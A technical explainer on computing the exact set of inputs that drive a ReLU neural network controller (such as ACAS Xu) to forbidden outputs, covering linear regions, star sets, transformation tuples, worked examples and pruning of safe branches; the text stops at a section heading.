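# Computing the Complete Set of Unsafe Inputs of a ReLU Neural Network

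## What is the complete unsafe input set of a ReLU network?

A ReLU network is a common and simple kind of neural network that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each hidden neuron (one between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and adds a constant called the bias. It then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a step called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Engineers use small ReLU networks as controllers. The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks score five possible manoeuvres from five measurements such as the distance to the other aircraft.

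The designers of a controller can often name outputs that it must never produce in certain situations. The complete unsafe input set contains every input, within those situations, that leads to a forbidden output. For a ReLU network, a computer can store this set exactly as a finite collection of flat-sided solids. Testing tries inputs one at a time, so it can't cover a continuous range. Most verification tools analyze the whole range at once, but they return only a yes-or-no answer or a single unsafe input.

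### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

Write the network as a function $f$ with $L$ hidden layers. For an input vector $x$, put $z_0 = x$ and compute

$$z_k = \max(0,\; W_k z_{k-1} + b_k) \quad (k = 1, \dots, L), \qquad f(x) = W_{L+1} z_L + b_{L+1}.$$

Here $W_k$ is a matrix of weights, $b_k$ is a vector of biases, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector is an affine map, so the maximum is the only part of the network that is not affine.

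A neuron is on for a given input if its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the record of all these states, a string $\pi \in \{0,1\}^N$ for a network with $N$ hidden neurons. Once the pattern is fixed, the maximum stops mattering: a neuron that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and a neuron that is off contributes zero. The whole network then collapses to one affine map,

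$$f(x) = A_\pi x + c_\pi.$$

Which inputs have the pattern $\pi$? A neuron in the first layer is on when a particular affine function of $x$ is positive, which is a linear inequality. With the first layer's states fixed, the numbers that reach the second layer are again affine in $x$, so the second layer's conditions are linear inequalities in $x$ as well, and so on through the network. Each neuron supplies one inequality. If $g_i^\pi(x)$ stands for the weighted sum plus bias of neuron $i$ under the pattern $\pi$, the inputs in question are

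$$R_\pi = \{x : g_i^\pi(x) \ge 0 \text{ if } \pi_i = 1, \;\; g_i^\pi(x) \le 0 \text{ if } \pi_i = 0\}.$$

A set of the form $\{x : Cx \le d\}$, with finitely many inequalities, is a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope. Inside a bounded set of inputs, each $R_\pi$ is therefore a polytope, and "linear region" will mean such a polytope. Neighbouring regions share their borders because both kinds of inequality allow equality. This is harmless because a neuron whose sum is exactly zero outputs zero whether it is counted as on or off. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem that the exact behaviour of a ReLU network is a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern, with one affine map on each.

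*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small example. The network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. The three neurons of the first layer receive $x$, $y$ and $-y$. If $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the first two neurons are on and the third is off, so the second layer receives $y - x$, $y$ and $0$. When $y > x$, the first two neurons of the second layer are also on, and the output is $(y - x) - y = -x$. When $y < x$, the first neuron of that layer is off, and the output is $-y$. Six neurons have 64 conceivable on/off patterns, but only seven occur in this network.

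The number of linear regions depends on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, under which this small network has seven, five, four or three regions. Some authors count only regions with positive volume. Others merge neighbouring regions on which the network computes the same affine map. Exact algorithms that cut the input set neuron by neuron do not merge regions, so they can produce more polytopes than the function has distinct pieces.

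### The property and the set of inputs that violate it

A property consists of a bounded set $I$ of inputs and a set $U$ of outputs that the network must not produce on them:

$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \notin U.$$

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, instead specify a set $Y$ of safe outputs, so $U$ is everything outside $Y$. If $Y$ is a polytope, $U$ is a finite union of half-spaces, one for each inequality that an output can violate, and is not itself a polytope. $U$ can also be unbounded. For example, "the first of five scores is the lowest" amounts to four linear inequalities, and the outputs that satisfy them extend to infinity.

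The exact reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces on $I$, and no others:

$$f(I) = \{f(x) : x \in I\}.$$

The property holds exactly when $f(I)$ and $U$ have no point in common. The unsafe input set is the corresponding object on the input side,

$$S = \{x \in I : f(x) \in U\} = I \cap f^{-1}(U),$$

where $f^{-1}(U)$, the preimage of $U$, collects all inputs that the network maps into $U$. (The notation does not require $f$ to be invertible.) $f(I)$ alone does not determine $S$. It tells an engineer which forbidden outputs occur, and to get from those to the inputs behind them an algorithm must have kept track of where each part of $f(I)$ came from.

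That $S$ is a finite union of polytopes takes only a few lines to show. Let $I$ be a polytope and let $U = \{y : Hy \le h\}$. On the region $R_\pi$ the network is the map $A_\pi x + c_\pi$, so an input there is unsafe exactly when

$$H A_\pi x \le h - H c_\pi.$$

This is another finite list of linear inequalities in $x$. Together with the inequalities of $I$ and $R_\pi$, it defines a polytope $P_\pi$, which may be empty. Every input in $I$ lies in some region, so $S$ is the union of the $P_\pi$ over all patterns, of which there are at most $2^N$. The non-empty $P_\pi$ are the unsafe pieces. If $I$ or $U$ is itself a finite union of polytopes, the same argument applies to each pair of members. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by working backward from the output. The preimage of a polytope is a polytope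 under an affine layer and a finite union of polytopes under a ReLU layer, so repeating these steps layer by layer leads back to the input. Both arguments work for a network of any size, though the amount of computation can grow exponentially with $N$.

We can illustrate this with an invented property for the small network above. Let $I$ be the square in which $x$ and $y$ both run from $-1$ to $1$, and let every output of $-\tfrac12$ or less be unsafe. Where $0 < x < y$, the output is $-x$, so the unsafe inputs are those with $x \ge \tfrac12$, which form a triangle with corners $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Where $0 < y \le x$, the output is $-y$, which gives the mirror-image triangle. Everywhere else the output is at least zero. The complete unsafe input set is therefore the small square on which both inputs are at least $\tfrac12$, represented as two triangles that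 meet along the diagonal. As this example shows, the number of polytopes a paper reports can be larger than the number of separate unsafe regions.

If only outputs strictly below a threshold are unsafe, the pieces of the unsafe set lack some of their faces. This usually doesn't matter, but it does here because the network outputs exactly zero on a whole quarter of the square, where $x \le 0$ and $y \ge 0$. If only negative outputs are unsafe, that quarter is safe, but an algorithm that replaced "less than zero" with "at most zero" would mark all of it as unsafe.

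### Deciding, finding one, finding all

Verification means deciding whether $S$ is empty, and a counterexample is a single point of $S$. The complete unsafe input set is all of $S$. We can see the difference by keeping the small network and the square fixed and changing only the threshold, from $-\tfrac12$ to $-0.99$.

| What one computes | Unsafe: output at most −½ | Unsafe: output at most −0.99 |
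|---|---|---|
| Verdict | violated | violated |
| A counterexample | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Exact reachable set | all outputs from −1 to 1 | all outputs from −1 to 1 |
| Share of the square that is unsafe | 1/16 | 1/40,000 |
| Complete unsafe input set | x and y both at least ½ | x and y both at least 0.99 |

A solver that stops at its first counterexample could return the same verdict and the same point in both cases, so the user would not learn that one fault is 2,500 times as large as the other. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists the questions that such an answer leaves open: how many violating inputs there are, how likely the network is to receive one in use, and which of two failing networks is safer. A later paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), adds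 the question of where the violating inputs lie. One unsafe network may fail only in a small area around the counterexample, while another may fail in many places far apart.

The count or volume of the unsafe inputs shows how large the set is, but not where the inputs are. Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of the property's inputs that violate it, and interpret it as the probability of a violation. This interpretation is correct if inputs are uniformly distributed over $I$, but a working controller's inputs seldom are. With the complete set, one can weight the unsafe inputs by the controller's actual input distribution.

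Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues remark in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that random simulation finds one counterexample efficiently, and that constructing the complete set is the challenging part. How efficient random simulation is depends on the size of the unsafe set. In the table, uniform sampling needs 16 tries on average to hit the larger unsafe set and 40,000 to hit the smaller one. With the threshold at $-1$, the property is still violated, but only at the single point $(1,1)$, which has no area, so random sampling would almost surely never find it. In general, deciding whether any counterexample exists is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

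### Sound, complete and exact

"Sound" and "complete" have fixed meanings in the field, and "complete" has two. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. A sound and complete verifier that always finishes gives the right answer every time.

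Many fast methods are sound but not complete. They compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, meaning a set guaranteed to contain it. If the over-approximation does not intersect $U$, neither does the reachable set, and the property holds. If it does intersect $U$, the result is inconclusive, because the intersection may contain only points outside the reachable set. Tran and colleagues call an analysis "exact" if it is both sound and complete. A computed set is exact if it equals the true set.

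A complete verifier must correctly answer whether any unsafe input exists, but it need not compute the complete unsafe input set $S$, and generally does not. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) write that two well-known exact solvers, Reluplex and Marabou, only determine whether an output in the unsafe domain exists. Computing $S$ also answers the verifier's question, since an unsafe input exists exactly when $S$ is not empty.

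The exact counting algorithm of Marzari and colleagues gets more out of a complete verifier by calling it repeatedly. It checks whether a box of inputs contains an unsafe point, and then whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half, until every remaining box is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. On an example network with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, this gave 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, or 87.7%. Without the rounding, the halving would never end along a slanted border between safe and unsafe inputs, because some box would always straddle it. Polytopes can have slanted sides, so a finite number of them can cover the unsafe set exactly.

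### Where the idea came from

Work on this computation began with the outputs a network can reach. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) takes a union of polyhedra as the input set and computes the exact reachable set layer by layer. The affine part of a layer maps each polyhedron to another polyhedron. The ReLU part cuts that polyhedron wherever a coordinate changes sign and sets the negative coordinates to zero, which again leaves finitely many polyhedra. By induction, the output set of every layer is a union of polyhedra.

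Their demonstration used a network with random weights, three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. A cube of inputs produced a reachable set of 1,250 polyhedra, and 8,000 outputs computed separately all fell inside it. This check could have shown that part of the set was missing, but not that the set was too large, so the claim that it is exact depends on the proof. The verifier that Xiang and colleagues built on this returned only SAFE or UNSAFE and did not trace unsafe outputs back to the inputs that produced them.

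Tran and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2017 paper, took that step in 2019. They stored each polytope as a star set, which consists of a centre, some basis vectors, and linear constraints on the vectors' coefficients. This format records which inputs produce each output polytope. They proved that it yields what they called the "complete counter input set", which no other method they knew of at the time could construct. For one ACAS Xu network and a property devised for the purpose, the set was a union of 60 polytopes. In March 2020 Yang and colleagues, from much the same group, published a second construction, which stores each polytope through its vertices, edges and higher faces. They used it to compute an unsafe input set of 104 polytopes for another ACAS Xu network.

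Researchers have since given this set several names. Matoba and Fleuret call such sets exact preimages. Marzari and colleagues named the task of finding all such regions AllDNN-Verification; they defined it for safe inputs and noted that it works equally for unsafe ones. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses both terms for the set of all inputs in a given domain that the network maps into a given set of outputs.

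## How does an exact reachable set lead back to the unsafe inputs?

An exact reachability algorithm produces a collection of output polytopes. If any of them overlaps the unsafe outputs $U$, the remaining task is to find the inputs responsible. The constructions of 2019 and 2020 do this by attaching to each polytope a record of the inputs it came from as they propagate it forward through the network. This avoids inverting the network, which is awkward because a ReLU layer maps every negative sum to zero, so many inputs can share one output.

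### The forward pass

The computation starts with the polytope $I$. As in the algorithm of Xiang and colleagues, each hidden layer first applies its affine map and then its ReLU step, in which the neurons act one at a time. For neuron $j$, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that coordinate $z_j$ takes on the polytope. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, distinguish three cases:

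- If $z_j$ is never negative, the polytope stays as it is.
- If $z_j$ is never positive, the algorithm sets it to zero everywhere, which projects the polytope onto the hyperplane $z_j = 0$.
- If $z_j$ takes both signs, the neuron is undecided. The algorithm cuts the polytope along $z_j = 0$, keeps the half where $z_j$ is positive and projects the half where it is negative.

Each polytope therefore becomes one or two polytopes, which go on to the next neuron. The output layer has no ReLU, so it applies a final affine map without splitting any polytopes.

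Finding the ranges takes much of the computation. For a polytope stored as a list of inequalities, finding each smallest or largest value means solving a linear program, which is the problem of optimizing a linear function under linear inequalities. The paper *NNV* (2020), on the software tool that grew out of the 2019 work, describes a faster way to estimate the ranges, so the tool solves fewer linear programs. If even a loose estimate rules out a change of sign, the neuron needs no cut.

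Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, work through a small example with two inputs that run from 0 to 2 and three hidden neurons that compute the sums $2x_1 + \tfrac12$, $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12$. The first sum is always positive, so its neuron needs no cut. The second runs from $-3$ to $1$, so the algorithm cuts the input square along $x_1 - x_2 = 1$. Where $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$, the input $x_1$ is at least 1 and the third sum is at least $\tfrac12$, so only the other side needs a cut for the third neuron. The two cuts divide the input square into three linear regions. Processing a layer's neurons in a different order changes the intermediate polytopes but not the layer's final reachable set.

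The paper's reachable set for this hidden layer has only two polytopes, though. After each cut, the algorithm checks whether one of the two resulting polytopes lies inside the other and, if so, deletes the inner one. Here, the inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \le \tfrac12$ produce the hidden values $(2x_1 + \tfrac12, 0, 0)$, and the inputs on the line $x_1 + x_2 = \tfrac12$ produce all the same values. Deleting the duplicate saves computation and leaves the set of outputs exact, but it also removes the only polytope that represented that corner of the input square. To recover the unsafe inputs, an algorithm has to keep such duplicates and record which inputs each came from.

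### Star sets: the input survives in the coefficients

Write a star set as $\langle c, V, P \rangle$, with its centre $c$, its basis vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, and the polytope $P$ of allowed coefficients. It stands for the set

$$\{\,c + V\alpha : \alpha \in P\,\}, \qquad P = \{\alpha : C\alpha \le d\}.$$

Any polytope of inputs can be written in this form by setting $c = 0$ and $V$ to the identity matrix, so that the coefficients $\alpha$ are the inputs. Each step of the forward pass is a short operation on the three parts. Let $c[j]$ be the $j$-th entry of $c$ and $V[j]$ the $j$-th row of $V$.

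| Step | Centre and basis | Allowed coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map $z \mapsto Wz + b$ | $Wc + b$ and $WV$ | unchanged |
| Cut, keeping $z_j \ge 0$ | unchanged | add $c[j] + V[j]\alpha \ge 0$ |
| Cut, keeping $z_j \le 0$ | unchanged | add $c[j] + V[j]\alpha \le 0$ |
| Projection onto $z_j = 0$ | set $c[j]$ and $V[j]$ to zero | unchanged |

(The documentation page NNV's *Star Set Reachability* describes the projection as zeroing a column of $V$. With the basis vectors as columns, it is the row that must go to zero; zeroing a column would remove one coefficient's effect on every neuron in the layer.)

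Every layer keeps the same coefficients, so a given $\alpha$ always stands for the same input, $c + V\alpha$, where $c$ and $V$ are the original centre and basis. A cut at a neuron deep in the network is a linear inequality on $\alpha$, so it cuts the input polytope too. The output star and the input star share their coefficients, so an engineer can convert one to the other by swapping the centre and basis.

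Tran and colleagues state this as their Theorem 2. Let $\langle c, V, P\rangle$ be the input star and let $\langle c_i, V_i, P_i\rangle$, for $i = 1, \dots, k$, be the output stars of the exact forward pass. Write

$$\bar P_i = \{\alpha \in P_i : c_i + V_i\alpha \in U\}$$

for the coefficients in $P_i$ that give an unsafe output. The network satisfies the property exactly when every $\bar P_i$ is empty. If it violates the property, the complete unsafe input set is

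$$S = \bigcup_{\bar P_i \neq \emptyset} \langle c, V, \bar P_i \rangle.$$

The proof shows by induction that two facts hold after each step of the forward pass. First, (a) the union of the current stars' coefficient sets is $P$. Second, (b) if the coefficient set of star $i$ contains $\alpha$, the steps so far map the input $c + V\alpha$ to $c_i + V_i\alpha$. Both hold at the start, when the only star is the input star. An affine map preserves them because it leaves the coefficient sets unchanged and $W(c_i + V_i\alpha) + b = (Wc_i + b) + (WV_i)\alpha$. A cut splits one coefficient set into two parts whose union is the original set, so (a) still holds. ReLU leaves coordinate $j$ unchanged on the positive half and sets it to zero on the negative half. Keeping $c_i[j]$ and $V_i[j]$ on the positive half and zeroing them on the negative half has the same effect, so (b) still holds.

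At the end, (b) gives $f(c + V\alpha) = c_i + V_i\alpha$ for every $\alpha$ in $P_i$. Any unsafe input in $I$ can be written as $c + V\alpha$ with $\alpha \in P$. By (a), this $\alpha$ lies in some $P_i$, and since the output is unsafe, it also lies in $\bar P_i$. The union therefore contains every unsafe input. Conversely, every point $c + V\alpha$ with $\alpha \in \bar P_i$ lies in $I$ and has an unsafe output, so the union contains only unsafe inputs. The statement about safety follows because $S$ is empty exactly when every $\bar P_i$ is empty.

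The proof doesn't invert $V_i$, because $V_i$ may not be invertible. For example, if every neuron in some layer is off, $V_i$ is the zero matrix and the star shrinks to a single output point. Its coefficient set $P_i$ still describes every input that leads to that point.

The record adds little to the size of each star. A star that starts with $m$ coefficients and $p$ inequalities still has $m$ coefficients at the output, and at most $p + N$ inequalities for a network with $N$ hidden neurons. The method is computationally demanding because of the number of stars.

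The argument also applies to other activation functions made of several straight segments. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) uses the same cuts for these functions. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a fixed factor $\gamma$ instead of setting them to zero, the algorithm multiplies row $j$ by $\gamma$ on the negative half. The paper also allows unbounded input sets, for which the exact steps stay the same.

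*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which uses one template of centre, basis and constrained coefficients for images, video and graphs as well as plain vectors. The tool over-approximates the ReLU step for graph networks, so using the template does not by itself guarantee a complete unsafe set. NNV's entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists constructing and visualizing the complete set of counterexamples as a function for networks that the tool can analyze exactly.

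### The transformation tuple

Yang and colleagues link the reachable set to the inputs more directly. Their transformation tuple $\langle Q, M, d\rangle$ represents the set $\{Mx + d : x \in Q\}$, where $Q$ is a polytope of inputs, $M$ is a matrix and $d$ is a vector. Initially, $Q$ is the input set $I$, $M$ is the identity matrix and $d = 0$. Applying a layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$ changes $M$ to $WM$ and $d$ to $Wd + b$, but leaves $Q$ unchanged.

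For an undecided neuron $j$, the algorithm does not cut the polytope inside the layer. It translates the hyperplane $z_j = 0$ into the input space, where it becomes

$$M[j]\,x + d[j] = 0,$$

and cuts $Q$ there. Both parts inherit $M$ and $d$, and on the part where the neuron is off, the algorithm sets $M[j]$ and $d[j]$ to zero. All the geometry therefore takes place in the input space, which has five dimensions for ACAS Xu, although each hidden layer of those networks has fifty neurons. When the pass ends, each $Q$ is a linear region within $I$, and $f(x) = Mx + d$ on it.

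The step back from an unsafe output is then the same substitution that showed the unsafe set to be a union of polytopes. Suppose that an output $y$ is unsafe if $a \cdot y + c \le 0$, for a row vector $a$ and a number $c$. Putting $y = Mx + d$ gives

$$(aM)\,x + (a \cdot d + c) \le 0,$$

a half-space of inputs, with which the algorithm cuts $Q$. The calculation takes one product of a vector and a matrix per inequality, and again no inverse.

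Star sets and transformation tuples contain the same information. An input star with centre $c_0$ and basis $V_0$ becomes an output star with centre $Mc_0 + d$ and basis $MV_0$, where $M$ and $d$ come from the tuple for the same region. If $c_0 = 0$ and $V_0$ is the identity, the output star has centre $d$ and basis $M$, and its set of allowed coefficients is $Q$. In practice, the two differ because Yang and colleagues store vertices and faces, which make it quick to check whether a hyperplane cuts a polytope.

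### A worked example

Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$, and the network

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. After the first affine map, the tuple holds the whole square, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sums run from $-2$ to $2$, so both neurons are undecided. The first neuron cuts the square along the diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ into two triangles and sets the top row of $M$ to zero on the triangle where it is off. The second neuron cuts each triangle along the other diagonal and sets the bottom row to zero where it is off. This leaves four triangles, each of area 1. The output weights are $(1 \;\; 1)$, so the last affine map adds the two rows of $M$. The sum is $(2 \;\; 0)$ with both neurons on, $(1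 \;\; 1)$ with only the first on, $(1 \; -1)$ with only the second on, and $(0 \;\; 0)$ with both off.

To apply the pull-back formula, we write the unsafe condition $y \ge 1$ as $-y + 1 \le 0$, so $a = -1$ and $c = 1$. With both neurons on, the condition becomes $-2x_1 + 1 \le 0$, or $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$. With both off, it becomes $1 \le 0$, which no input satisfies.

| Neurons that are on | Corners of the linear region | Output | Corners of the unsafe piece | Unsafe area |
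|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | $2x_1$ | (½, ½), (1, 1), (1, −1), (½, −½) | 0.75 |
| first only | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | $x_1 + x_2$ | (½, ½), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| second only | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | $x_1 - x_2$ | (½, −½), (1, −1), (0, −1) | 0.25 |
| neither | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | none | 0 |

The unsafe inputs have a total area of 1.25, which is 31.25% of the square. They form a thick bracket that opens to the left. This set is not convex, and an exact description of it as a union of polytopes needs at least three. The inputs $(0, 1)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(\tfrac12, 0)$ are all unsafe, with an output of 1, but the midpoint of each pair is safe. The midpoint of the first two, $(0, 0)$, gives 0, and the other two midpoints give $\tfrac34$. A convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so each of these three inputs must be in a different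 polytope.

The bounding box of the unsafe set, the smallest axis-aligned rectangle that contains it, runs from 0 to 1 in $x_1$ and from $-1$ to $1$ in $x_2$. Its area is 2, of which 0.75 is safe. All four of its corners are unsafe, so no smaller convex set contains every unsafe input. An engineer who switched the controller off throughout the box would prevent every violation, but if inputs were spread evenly over the box, the network would handle 37.5% of them correctly.

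On the output side, three of the four stars are the interval from 0 to 2 and the fourth is the single point 0, so the exact reachable set is just that interval. Output stars can therefore coincide completely, although NNV's documentation page *Verification Methods* describes those of an exact analysis as disjoint. The input polytopes overlap only along their borders.

Deleting duplicate polytopes would lose unsafe inputs in this example. When the first neuron is off, the hidden layer's intermediate values are $(0, z_2)$ with $z_2$ between $-2$ and $2$. These values already form an edge of the polytope for the inputs that turn the neuron on, so the deletion rule would discard them. The same would happen at the second neuron, leaving only the region where both neurons are on. Its outputs still fill the interval from 0 to 2, so the reachable set would be exactly right, but tracing it back would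 find an unsafe area of 0.75 and miss the other 0.50.

### Safe sets with more than one side

In the theorem as Tran and colleagues print it, the safe outputs satisfy a list of inequalities $Cy \le d$, and the unsafe part of each output star is a single star. This is correct if the list has one inequality. With $s$ inequalities, the unsafe outputs are instead a union of half-spaces:

$$U = \bigcup_{r=1}^{s} \{\,y : C[r]\,y > d[r]\,\}.$$

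One output star can then lead to up to $s$ unsafe pieces. Suppose the safe outputs in the worked example are those from $\tfrac12$ to $1\tfrac12$. In the region with both neurons on, the output is $2x_1$, so the inputs there are unsafe when $x_1 < \tfrac14$ or $x_1 > \tfrac34$. These inputs form a small triangle and a trapezoid with a safe strip between them, so a single star cannot represent both.

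The theorem's proof does not need $U$ to be convex, so the remedy is to intersect each output star with each half-space and take the union of the results. If the network has two or more outputs, a single output vector can break several inequalities at once, so the corresponding pieces can overlap. Adding their volumes would count the overlap more than once. An algorithm can prevent this by requiring inequalities 1 to $r - 1$ to hold in the piece that breaks inequality $r$.

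Whether the extra pieces arise depends on the form of the property. A property that forbids one combination of outputs, such as one score above a threshold while another is below a second threshold, has a convex unsafe set. The ACAS Xu property that Tran and colleagues devised for their demonstration was of this kind, which is why 60 output stars gave exactly 60 unsafe pieces. A property that requires one particular score to be the lowest of five can fail in four ways, so each output star can give up to four pieces.

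### Inputs on a boundary

Inputs for which a neuron's sum is exactly zero lie on the boundary between the two halves of the cut. Tran and colleagues put them in the positive half in their text but in both halves in their illustration, and Yang and colleagues put them in both. Linear-programming solvers normally work with inequalities that allow equality, so a program tends to include the boundary in both halves, regardless of the definition in the text.

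This does not change the unsafe set, since the neuron outputs zero either way. In the worked example, the segment from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(1, 1)$ belongs to two unsafe pieces, but it has no area, so the total area of 1.25 is still correct.

The number of pieces is less reliable. If only outputs of 2 or more were unsafe, the unsafe set would be the right-hand edge of the square. The region with both neurons on would contain the whole edge, and two neighbouring regions would each contain only one of its end points. A program that counts every non-empty intersection would report three pieces, though two of them are single points already included in the third.

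If the property excludes equality at the boundary of the unsafe outputs, allowing it can wrongly mark as unsafe a whole region of inputs on which the output is constant. When the safe outputs are those with $Cy \le d$, a check can avoid this false alarm by maximizing $C[r]\,y - d[r]$ for each row $r$ over each output star, which is again a linear program. A maximum above zero proves a violation, and a maximum of exactly zero means that the star only touches the boundary.

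### One reachable set, several properties

The forward pass doesn't depend on the unsafe outputs $U$. The algorithm uses them only at the end, when it intersects them with the output stars or pulls them back through the tuples. After computing the reachable set for the inputs $I$, an engineer can therefore check any number of output conditions on those inputs without a second forward pass. Each new condition takes a few linear inequalities and one feasibility check per star. In the worked example, raising the unsafe threshold from 1 to $1\tfrac12$ changes only the number $c$ in the pull-back formula. The three pieces shrink to areas of 0.4375, 0.0625 and 0.0625, together about 14% of the square.

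Reusing the reachable set for several properties can save a lot of time because the forward pass is the slowest part. It took about 95% of the running time on average in Tran and colleagues' ACAS Xu experiments. Yang and colleagues also reuse one reachable set for the first two standard ACAS Xu properties, which place different conditions on the outputs for the same range of inputs. The solvers Reluplex and Marabou have to start again for each property.

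One can also use the stored set to answer questions about any smaller polytope of inputs inside $I$ by adding that polytope's inequalities to every coefficient set. Yang and colleagues suggest building a library this way. One would divide a wide range of inputs into parts, compute the reachable set of each part once, and look up the answers to later questions. The library would be valid only for the network that produced it, because a change in the weights can move the cuts as well as the outputs. One would then have to run the forward pass again.

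The full reachable set can be reused to check other properties, but computing it involves unnecessary work when only one property matters. The algorithm follows every linear region to the output, including regions that are entirely safe, and Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that such regions account for much of the computation. An algorithm that checks the property early can drop safe regions before the last layer, but those regions will then be missing when another property is checked.

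## Can the computation skip the safe regions or run backwards?

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one unsafe input, but an algorithm that computes the complete unsafe input set must continue, because a violation in one linear region doesn't show whether the others are safe. If the network satisfies the property, the two tasks take much the same work, since both have to rule out every input. If the network violates the property, the verifier may finish almost immediately, with most of the full computation still to do.

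The full computation can still discard any group of inputs that it proves safe, which the forward pass described so far doesn't do.

### Dropping safe branches early

The cuts of the forward pass form a tree. The input set $I$ is the root, each cut makes two branches, and the leaves are the linear regions. In the 2021 preprint of *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang and colleagues search this tree depth first, which means following one branch to the output before starting on the next. They test each intermediate polytope before cutting it further:

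1. Compute a quick over-approximation of all the outputs that the polytope can still lead to.
2. If the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe outputs $U$, discard the polytope.
3. Otherwise continue the exact pass, which may split the polytope, and treat each part in the same way.
4. When a polytope reaches the output layer, intersect its exact output set with $U$ and pull the result back to the inputs.

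This loses no unsafe input. Suppose $x$ is unsafe. Each cut keeps both sides, so at every depth some polytope contains $x$ unless the algorithm has discarded it. The over-approximation for that polytope contains $f(x)$, which lies in $U$, so step 2 can't discard the polytope. The input $x$ therefore reaches a leaf, where the exact pull-back includes it and removes any safe inputs that remain. A loose over-approximation slows the computation without making the answer wrong.

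A small change to the earlier worked example shows the saving. The input square and the hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, stay the same, but the output is now $y = 2h_1 + h_2$, and outputs of 3 or more are unsafe. Both hidden values lie between 0 and 2, so a crude upper bound on the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 2 = 6$. Since 6 is above the threshold of 3, this bound can't rule out unsafe outputs, and the algorithm cuts the square along $x_1 + x_2 = 0$.

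On the half where the first neuron is off, the output is at most 2, so the algorithm discards that half without cutting it for the second neuron. On the other half the crude bound is still 6, so the algorithm cuts it into two triangles, one where the second neuron is on and one where it is off. With both neurons on, the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, and the unsafe piece is the triangle with corners $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. With only the first on, the output is $2(x_1 + x_2)$, and the unsafe piece has corners $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$. The two unsafe pieces have areas $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac1{16}$, together about 4.7% of the square.

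How much pruning helps depends on the network. For controllers trained by trial and error on a simulated rocket-landing task, Yang and colleagues report that the pruned search was 3.6 to 6.8 times as fast as exact analysis without pruning and used 64.5% less memory on average. The lowest ratio in their table of running times is nearer 3.3. They found no clear gain on HorizontalCAS, a family of networks that advise aircraft on turns. One plausible reason is that pruning helps only when a bound excludes a large branch near the root. If most branches stay inconclusive until late, the algorithm computes many bounds and discards little.

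Working depth first also limits memory use. If the algorithm splits polytopes on one neuron at a time, it stores at most one unprocessed polytope per neuron on the current path, plus the unsafe pieces it has already found. A pass that finishes each layer before starting the next has to store every polytope of that layer at once.

An algorithm can also trim a branch that it can't discard. *Out of the Shadows*, a 2025 paper on neural network verification, over-approximates the outputs in a form that shares its coefficients with the input set, much as star sets do. The inequalities that define $U$ then become inequalities on the shared coefficients, and these cut away inputs that are provably safe. Repeating the step shrinks the input set; in one of the paper's examples, nothing unsafe remained after four rounds, which verified the network. In general, the remaining set may still include safe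 inputs, but it contains every unsafe one, so an exact algorithm could start from this smaller set and return the same answer.

### Veritex

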